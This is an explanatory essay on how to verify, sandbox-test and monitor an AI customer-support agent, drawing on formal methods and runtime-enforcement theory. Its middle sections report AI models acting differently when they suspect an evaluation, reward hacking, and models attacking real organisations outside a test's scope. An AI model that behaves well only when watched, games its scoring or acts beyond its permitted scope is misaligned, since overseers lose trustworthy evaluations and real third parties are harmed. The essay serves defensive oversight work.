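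These replies are convincing for engineered systems with well-understood physics, but less so for the shop. The shop's world model might include the assumption that a warehouse scan means the goods have come back, and a verifier could then prove that money goes out only after a scan. A customer who returns a box containing a brick would still get a refund, and the proof would still be valid. The shop could widen its model to allow for bricks, but then no plan that relies on the scan would be provably safe.

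Since 2024, the three parts have progressed very unevenly, and the verifier has improved most. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (September 2026) wrote that the bottleneck had moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. That bottleneck is still severe for agents. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees about an agent's whole task.

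### Proofs about software get cheaper

Mathematics can describe ordinary software more exactly, because a program is already a system of symbols. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers announced a proof that its C code matched an abstract specification. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

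Researchers have continued to extend that proof. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced that it had proved confidentiality for the kernel on AArch64, a common processor design. The proof shows that, under a published list of assumptions, the kernel prevents a program from learning information without authorisation. Confidentiality of this kind is a hyperproperty.

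Language models are reducing the effort such work takes. Developers write proofs for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models, because the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The AI company Theorem reports in *lf-lean* that it translated verified material from Rocq to Lean 350 times faster than people could have verified it by hand.

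In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many random inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into theorems about all inputs up to a size limit, then proved the theorems.

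EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 of these test programs. For any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The theorems assume a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, a mathematical model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other bugs or cover parts of a library that the test program never calls.

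The project took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The new project took a few weeks and seL4 took 20 person-years, but they proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program does not fail in certain ways. A library that always returned wrong answers could pass if it never crashed and no assertion caught the mistake. OpenNET mentions one proof closer to seL4's, which shows that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm follows its published standard.

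Developers have also begun to apply these methods to harnesses. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had a model formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but note that finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct.

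### VeriGuard

Developers can verify only the part of a harness that decides whether an action may go ahead. VeriGuard (Miculicich et al., 2025) does this in two stages. Before the agent runs, a language model turns the user's safety requirements into a checking function and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet. The system tests the function and passes it to a program verifier. If either step fails, the model revises its work and the system checks it again. Once the agent is running, the verified function checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out.

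For the shop, the function might look like this:

```
def may_refund(order_id, amount, approvals):
    # must hold: if the result is True, staff approved this
    # order, and the amount is no more than they approved
    return order_id in approvals and amount <= approvals[order_id]
```

A verifier can prove that this function meets the condition in the comment for every possible input. That proof holds however unreliable the language model that wrote the function is. But the same model also wrote the conditions, and the proof will not catch any mistake it made in translating the user's wishes into them.

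Even this short condition has a gap. If staff approve a refund of $50, the agent can call the tool ten times and send $500, because each call satisfies the condition separately. The shop's rule R1 has the same gap, since it requires only an earlier approval for the order and does not limit the number of refunds. The harness could fix this by deleting each approval when it is used, and the shop would have to add that requirement to R1.

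### Cedar

The shop could also write its rules in a language whose decision engine other people have already studied. Cedar, which Amazon developed for controlling access to software, is one such language. A Cedar rule for R1 might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { resource.staff_approved };
```

Here `principal` is whoever makes the request, and `resource` is the order. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. So a colleague who later adds a broad `permit` rule cannot accidentally allow unapproved refunds.

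Cedar's developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that it has these properties. If an order had no `staff_approved` field, Cedar would fail to evaluate the rule above and skip it, which could let a refund through. Cedar's validator checks rules in advance against a description of the data. The developers also proved that rules which pass this check cannot fail in this way, provided the data match the description.

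The engine that customers use is a separate program written in Rust. To check that it matches the Lean model covered by the proofs, the developers send large numbers of random requests to both and compare the answers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and that this comparison and other randomised tests exposed 21 more across the system.

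Because Cedar has no loops, a solver can also answer questions about every possible request, such as whether a new set of rules permits anything that the old set refused. Static analysis cannot give such exact answers for programs in general.

In December 2025 Amazon added Cedar checks to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway checks each tool call against the rules before passing it on. The rules can refer to the user, the tool and its arguments, so a company can, for example, cap the size of refunds. However, Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so for R1 the harness has to record the approval and supply it as data. The proofs about Cedar do not cover the code that does this.

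### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For a machine-checked proof, it includes the proof checker and the statement of the theorem. If developers proved the theorem about a translated copy of the program, it also includes the translation. The Ethereum Foundation published a list of the trusted computing base for a project's proofs about SP1, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list included the tools that extracted the code into Lean, the official description of the processor and any axioms the proofs relied on.

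Bugs do turn up in these places. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes two flaws in lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs. One was in the code that reads archive files, which had no proofs. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The second was more serious because it could affect other Lean programs, however thorough their proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but does not place much confidence in a system just because it is labeled "formally verified".

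An agent's harness is often a Python program, so a proof about its source code also depends on CPython, the standard program for running Python. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy parts of CPython into Lean, test each copy against the original and prove theorems about it. By November 2026 they had covered 16% of CPython and found 418 apparent bugs, about 55 of which could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Their theorems are about the Lean copies, and the evidence that these copies match CPython comes from testing, as with Cedar.

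Developers can shrink the trusted base by proving facts about the compiled program instead of its source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete x86 Linux program. A compiler bug cannot invalidate the proof, because the theorem is about the compiler's output. The proof still depends on an accurate model of the processor and the operating system.

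### From the checker to the agent

If the shop proves that the approval check in `issue_refund` works, and that no other code can send money or record an approval that staff did not give, R1 holds in every run, whatever the model does. The shop can switch to a new model without repeating the proof.

The same approach can protect some secrets. The shop could run a separate copy of the agent for each customer on a kernel like seL4, and give each copy access only to that customer's records. The kernel would then stop one copy from reading another's data, so the model could not leak details it never received. But the seL4 proof does not cover timing, so the time one program takes to run might still reveal something to another.

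Neither guarantee helps with R3, which requires the agent to answer every request. The proof of R1 also does not cover whether staff make good decisions. The model may write the explanation that staff read when they decide on a refund, and if it falsely reports that the goods have arrived, they may approve a payment they should have refused. The shop can reduce this risk by having the harness show staff the warehouse record alongside the explanation.

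## Trial runs in a sandbox

Proofs and code review can guarantee that the shop's agent never refunds an order without approval, but they don't show how well it behaves within that limit. It might answer 99% of customers or only 60%, and some of its emails might promise refunds that staff have refused. To find out, the shop can start with dry runs in a sandbox, an isolated or simulated environment where mistakes should do no real damage. (Companies also use sandboxes to confine agents permanently, during real work.)

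### Copies, emulators and previews

The most direct approach is to test the agent on a copy of its environment. The shop could copy its order database, fill a test inbox with old messages, and replace the payment service with a stand-in that records refunds without sending money. It could then run the agent thousands of times and count the violations. This approach runs the real tool code, but someone has to build a copy of every system the agent touches, and no customers reply to the agent's messages during the test.

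An emulator avoids most of that work by having a language model invent the tools' results. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method with a system called ToolEmu, which gives a model the tool's description and the agent's call and has it write a plausible reply. If the agent looks up order 117, the model might invent a customer, an address and a pair of shoes. Developers can therefore test an agent with tools that don't exist yet. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world.

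Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of emulation in *Shall We Approve?*. The result is a model's prediction of what a call will do, which may differ from what the code does. If a bug in the shop's `lookup_order` sometimes returned the wrong customer's record, an emulator given only the tool's description would have no basis for reproducing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI have since used simulated tools to imitate agents at work inside the company. Their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calls the results promising but describes realistic tools as a central challenge, because a tool's reply often depends on the state of an outside system.

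A preview is a trial of the specific task the agent is about to carry out. Before the agent handles a customer's message for real, the harness runs the agent on a copy of the current data, and a person or program reviews what it did. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026) describes such a system for company data. The agent changes an isolated copy, and the system logs each operation with its arguments, result and time so that an auditor can replay the sequence later.

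### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the shop runs its agent n times on a copy and sees no violation. If each run independently breaks a rule with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest violation rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such series would be clean. But at 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 0.1% means ten violations a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. To rule out a rate above one violation a year at that volume with the same confidence, the shop would need about 11 million clean runs.

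Long tasks make matters worse because small error rates accumulate. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

For the support agent, which is limited to 15 steps, the chance of an error is 14%. To keep that chance below 0.1% in a 50-step run, an agent could make only about one error per 50,000 steps. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice an early mistake and correct it, or build the rest of its work on it.

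The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent samples of what the agent will face. If the shop tests 30 messages 100 times each, it has 3,000 runs. But if violations depend mainly on what the message says, n is effectively 30, and the upper bound on the share of messages that cause violations is about 10%. The bound does not apply to attackers. If a fraudster finds wording that makes the agent reveal another customer's address, that wording will arrive far more often than it did in the tests.

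### The case of aircraft software

For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the usual target was at most one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no realistic amount of testing could establish such a rate. By the 3/n bound, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of testing, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

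Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the program and assuming that the versions will rarely fail together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny combined rate, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. Checking their independence to the required precision would take as much testing as before.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The probability that it survives another T hours is roughly

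t / (t + T)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only about one half. Claiming much more than that requires strong evidence from outside the test.

The shop does not need a rate as low as one in a billion, though, and testing has become much more informative for more modest targets. Before each release of a new model, Williams and colleagues estimated how often it would misbehave in use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers compared their estimates with the observed rates.

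The whole project used about 1.3 million conversations. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases.

This method makes n very large and draws the inputs from real use, so it can measure rates of a few in 100,000 without refuting the classical argument. But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the outcomes, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed substantially. The method also tests only one reply at a time, whereas an agent's mistakes may depend on ten earlier steps.

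### From the trial to the real run

A conventional program normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same state, but an agent may not. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely candidates, so an agent that asked for approval before issuing a refund in a preview may issue it without asking in the real run. The harness could record the tool calls from the preview and replay them exactly, but then the agent could not react to anything new.

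The real environment may also differ from its simulated copy. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A mismatch between the simulated and real environments appears to have been the main cause. They calculate that with a perfect match, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

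A small difference in the environment can greatly change what an agent's commands do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for rebuilding a program. A file called a Makefile determines what it deletes. In one project it removes only temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history, so a harmless trial in the first project is no evidence that the command is safe in the second.

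Finally, the world can change between a preview and the real run. The shop might preview a refund for order 117 at noon and issue it at 12:05, after a staff member has already refunded the order by hand. The harness can reduce this risk by checking, just before it acts, that the records the agent relied on haven't changed.

### When the model suspects a test

A language model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is in a trial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The finding also appears in a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

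The 96% figure shows that AISI had very few chances to observe this model in a test it took entirely at face value. It does not show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that its suspicion changed what it did. It also applies to only one set of tests, and we would need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If it were suspicious in 96% of real tasks too, the tests might still be a fair sample of its behaviour.

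Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 also provides evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A judge scored transcripts after an investigator had examined the model's internal activity. The judge assessed that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

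Experiments that change only what the model is told are more direct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which come from a few days' work on a single task, very tentative.

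The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, and stating the correct purpose had the opposite effect from stating an incorrect one. This may explain peralice's result too, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

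The shop's 3,000 clean trials therefore bound the agent's violation rate only under the trial's conditions. Realistic inputs help. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, models suspected a test about as rarely as in actual use. The shop should therefore test with old customer emails, with personal details removed, instead of invented ones. Choosing a model from another country won't avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

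### Trials that were not dry

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. In a July 2026 test, AISI asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

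Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a sandbox as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a shop's agent emails customer records to a stranger during a test, the shop should not dismiss the leak just because the agent had guessed that the stranger was fictional.

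Testers are sometimes wrong about whether a sandbox is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Still, before testers put an agent in a sandbox, they should check that it is closed by trying to get out themselves.

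### Committing the trial itself

The agent's real run may take a different path from the preview. One remedy is for the harness to run the agent only once, on a copy. A reviewer inspects the resulting changes, and the harness then either keeps them (a commit) or restores the earlier state (a rollback).

Databases have long used this method, under the name of transactions. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) applies it to tool calls. If Sₜ is the state of the environment before a call C, and Δ_C is the set of changes that the call makes, then

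Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Δ_C if C succeeds, and Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ if C fails.

A trial run in a sandbox prevents a call that crashes halfway from leaving partial changes behind. But the run counts as a success whenever the command runs properly, even if it deletes the wrong folder, so someone still has to judge the changes.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that adds this judgement for coding agents. It works as follows:

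1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under one kilobyte, and gives this to a separate language model along with the user's request.
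4. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the command's output to the agent. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks in which the agent has to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command.

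| Approach | Harm, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's automatic approval | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

YoloFS did worse than Caper because it leaves the agent to undo its own mistakes. The agent did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. On SABER, however, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval step (57.4%). Caper is fairly fast. The approving model typically took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second per approved command.

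In a comparison directly relevant to emulators, the researchers had the same approving model predict a command's effects from the files involved instead of observing them. Harm on YoloFS-Ext was 3.9%, slightly lower than with observation, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because its predictions were uncertain and it tended to refuse in uncertain cases. Observation also requires an approving model with good judgement. With a weaker model, harm was 33.3% even when the model was given the observed effects.

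These results come from one run per task, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Such an attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm inside it, or one that waits a week before doing damage. They could also split the damage across several commands that each look harmless. *Cordon* (2026) addresses this splitting by holding all of a task's changes, including unsent messages, and then committing or cancelling them together.

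Where real tools can't run on a copy, the harness can compute the effects on a model of the world. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated medical evacuations. The system tries each tool call on a shadow copy of the mission's data and commits it only if the result complies with the rules. A planner that had not been given the rules broke them in most missions without this check and in none with it. About four in five of the missions with a refused action still ended acceptably. These figures depend on an accurate shadow copy, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than in a field hospital.

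### Actions that nobody can take back

A rollback affects only what is inside the sandbox. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can save and restore an agent's environment in milliseconds but does not undo anything on other computers. The paper lists three options for changes to a remote system. The remote service can hold the change until it receives a final confirmation, or the harness can delay sending the request. If the change has already happened, a second action can compensate for it, as when a shop asks a customer to return money it sent by mistake.

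The support agent's tools differ in how well these options suit them:

| Tool | What the harness can hold back | What nobody can take back |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | The payment, in a queue until the run passes inspection | Money that the customer has withdrawn and won't return |
| `send_email` | The message, in an outbox | A message that has reached the recipient |
| `delete_record` | The final erasure, for example for 30 days | A record erased without a backup |
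| `request_approval` | Nothing, because a real person has to answer | The time that staff spend on the request |

Email is the hardest of these for the shop. The harness can hold a final reply in the outbox while a reviewer checks that it doesn't promise a refund that was refused or contain another customer's address. But if the agent needs to ask "Which of your two orders do you mean?", it can't continue until the email is sent and the customer answers. The shop then has to inspect that email, send it for real, and start a new trial when the reply comes in.

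## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

Some of an agent's actions have to take effect during the run, as when the support agent emails a customer a question and waits for the answer. The last chance to prevent a violation then comes after the harness receives the tool call and before it executes the call. An enforcing monitor runs at this point and uses the trace so far and the proposed action to determine whether to allow the action.

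*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program one step at a time and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. Firewalls and the file-permission checks in operating systems work this way.

### Why halting monitors enforce only safety properties

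Let P be the set of runs, finite or infinite, that a rule allows. P includes finite runs because a monitor can end a run at any point. Schneider derives three conditions that the rule must meet for a monitor to enforce it exactly.

The monitor observes only one run, so it must judge that run without comparing it with others. A program therefore complies with the rule if and only if each of its runs, taken alone, belongs to P, the set of runs the rule allows.

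The monitor also cannot rely on the future. Suppose the shop adopted a lax version of R1, under which staff may approve a refund either before or after the agent issues it. An unapproved refund would break this rule for the moment, but a later approval would repair the breach. A monitor can't let the refund through in the hope of an approval, because the run might end first. It has to block the refund, and then it is enforcing R1 instead of the lax version. So if a monitor enforces a rule exactly, no continuation β can repair a forbidden finite trace α:

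α ∉ P ⇒ ∀β: αβ ∉ P

Finally, the monitor has to act at some particular moment. If it rejects a run σ, it does so after some finite number of steps i:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σᵢ ∉ P

Putting σᵢ in place of α combines the two formulas:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

This is the definition of a safety property, so every rule that a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property. Schneider pointed out that there are also safety properties a halting monitor cannot enforce, and these exceptions matter for agents.

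Monitors can therefore be combined. If one monitor enforces R1 and another enforces R2, running both enforces both rules, because cutting a run short never breaks a safety property. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it, but the strict rule may block legitimate work. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every action implies all the others but allows no work at all.

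### A security automaton for R2

Schneider specifies rules with security automata. His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it accepts every action, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In that state it has a transition for every action except sending. If the program attempts an action that has no transition from the current state, the monitor halts it.

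R2, which forbids emails to outside addresses after the agent has read customer records, has the same form:

```
records_read = False

def allow(action):
    global records_read
    if (action.name == "send_email" and is_outside(action.to)
            and records_read):
        return False              # no transition, so block it
    if action.name == "lookup_order":
        records_read = True
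    return True
```

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent looks up the order, replies to the customer and then writes to the courier:

| Proposed action | State before it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | No records read | Allowed |
| `lookup_order` for order 117 | No records read | Allowed, and the state changes |
| `send_email` to the customer | Records read | Allowed |
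| `send_email` to the courier | Records read | Blocked |

Had the agent written to the courier before looking up the order, the monitor would have allowed both emails.

For R1, the automaton's state is the set of orders that staff have approved for a refund. The monitor follows only the path the agent takes and intervenes only if the agent attempts an unapproved refund. The static search, by contrast, raised an alarm for any open loop with a refund tool.

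Recent systems for agents use the same construction. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which the monitor suspends each tool call and computes the state that the call would lead to. If the rule forbids that state, the monitor discards the state and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the harness runs the tool and the monitor keeps the new state. Schneider had already found that letting a monitor report an error instead of halting the program does not change which rules are enforceable.

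### Applying the theorem to the shop's rules

A monitor can enforce R1 because R1 is a safety property and the harness can hold each refund until it has checked for an approval.

R3 requires the agent to eventually answer every request. This is a liveness property, so the monitor should never step in to enforce it. Halting the agent would only guarantee that it doesn't answer.

The requirement that secrets do not influence outputs poses a different problem. It is a hyperproperty, meaning that it applies to a set of runs, and a monitor sees only one run. Schneider concludes that no monitor can enforce exactly this requirement, and that monitors said to prevent information leaks enforce a stricter one.

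One such rule the shop could choose is that each run may open only the records of the customer whose request the agent is handling. If the agent also keeps no memory between runs and has no other source of customer data, its reply cannot depend on anyone else's records. The rule is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by checking the argument of each `lookup_order` call. But it would also block an agent that needs to compare two orders because a courier has swapped the parcels, even if the reply would have revealed nothing about the other customer. Systems that track which data has influenced each action can be more precise, but they too enforce a substitute for the original requirement.

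### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's monitor can only accept an action or stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor, modeled as an edit automaton, that can also suppress the program's actions and insert its own. They require it to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs comply with the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of runs that already comply.

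An edit automaton can report an action as done while holding it back. Suppose the shop requires every run that takes any action to eventually write an entry in an audit log. This is a liveness property, because the entry could always come later. When the agent issues a refund, the monitor reports success but holds the payment. If the agent then writes the log entry, the monitor releases the payment and the entry together. If the agent never writes it, the monitor releases nothing, and the resulting empty run complies with the rule.

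Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for every "infinite renewal property", provided that a program can decide whether a finite trace complies and that the empty trace does. P is a renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

σ ∈ P ⇔ σᵢ ∈ P for infinitely many i

An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything so far complies. At each such point, the monitor can release the actions it has been holding. All safety properties are renewal properties, as are some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. Database transactions fit this pattern well because the data is in order at the end of each transaction, even if it was not in the middle.

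R3 does not fit, at least for an agent that works through a shared inbox. Suppose a second request arrives before the agent answers the first, a third arrives before it answers the second, and so on forever. The agent answers every request, so the run complies with R3. But after the first message some customer is always waiting, so the monitor would never reach a point where the run so far complied with R3, and it would hold back every reply. Ligatti and colleagues give the same argument for programs that must eventually release each resource they open.

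The shop's runs are finite because the harness stops after 15 steps, which in theory makes an edit automaton far more powerful. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), note that if every run ends, the monitor can suppress all actions until the run is over, then replay or discard them. This lets it enforce any computable rule about single runs, as long as doing nothing complies with the rule. The commit-or-rollback systems described earlier use essentially this method. *Kairos* (2026), a system that holds an agent's outgoing effects and releases them after a check, cites the theory of edit automata to support its claim that it enforces strictly more than a monitor that can only allow or halt.

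Monitors, like trial runs, are limited because some actions have to happen for real before the agent can continue. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action, for instance if the action needs a secret key that the monitor lacks.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable because a monitor cannot stop time. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues developed this point into a general theory that divides events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and observable ones, which it can only detect.

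In a system where each clock tick marks a unit of time, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can count the ticks and block every login until enough have passed.

The other rule requires the system to deliver a response within three time units of each request. Consider the trace

request, tick, tick, tick

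This trace still complies because the response could arrive now. If the next event is another tick, the deadline has passed and nothing can repair the violation, so the rule is a safety property. But the monitor cannot prevent the tick that completes the violation, and halting the system earlier would not produce the response.

Basin and colleagues proved that a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if it meets three conditions:

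- Every violating run contains a point, just after a controllable event, from which no continuation complies.
- A program can decide whether any given finite trace could still be part of a compliant run.
- The empty trace complies.

These conditions are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's were only necessary. If a rule is written as a finite automaton, a program can check in advance whether it is enforceable, although the check may be slow for large automata. No algorithm can decide this for every rule written as a pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack as memory.

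The support agent's events divide as follows:

| Event | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| The model requests a tool call | Stop the call before it takes effect |
| A tool returns a result | Withhold the result from the model, but not undo what the tool did |
| A customer's message arrives | Observe it |
| Staff approve or refuse a refund | Observe it |
| An hour passes | Observe it |

Adding a 24-hour deadline to R3 makes it a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by halting the agent, for the same reason as with the delivery rule. The shop could instead measure the deadline in steps, allowing the agent at most ten tool calls before it answers. A monitor can enforce this by stopping the agent before the eleventh call, but the customer would still have no answer even though the agent complied with the rule.

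A monitor that can insert actions does better, because after 23 hours it could send the customer a standard message and pass the request to staff. This satisfies R3 only if the shop counts a standard message as an answer. The shop also has to make sure that the monitor keeps running if the agent crashes and that the mail server is working.

When the shop writes a new rule, it should therefore ask which event would complete a violation. The monitor can enforce "No refund within 24 hours of a refusal by staff", because the completing event is a refund. It cannot enforce "Staff never refuse a refund that the agent has already promised", where the completing event may be the refusal. The shop could replace that rule with "The agent never promises a refund before staff approve it", but the monitor would then need a way to recognise a promise in an email.

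### Verdicts that may never come

A monitor that only reports violations doesn't need to control any events, but it can still lack a definite verdict to report. Its verdict is true if every continuation of the run complies, false if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise.

While a run continues, R1 can become false but not true, and R3 can become neither true nor false. "The agent contacts staff at least once" behaves in the opposite way to R1, since it becomes true at the first contact and cannot become false while the run continues.

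Researchers call a rule monitorable if watching for a verdict is worthwhile. Under a standard definition from Pnueli and Zaks, every finite trace must have some continuation that would settle whether the rule holds. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) adopts this as the classical definition. R1 meets it, but R3 does not.

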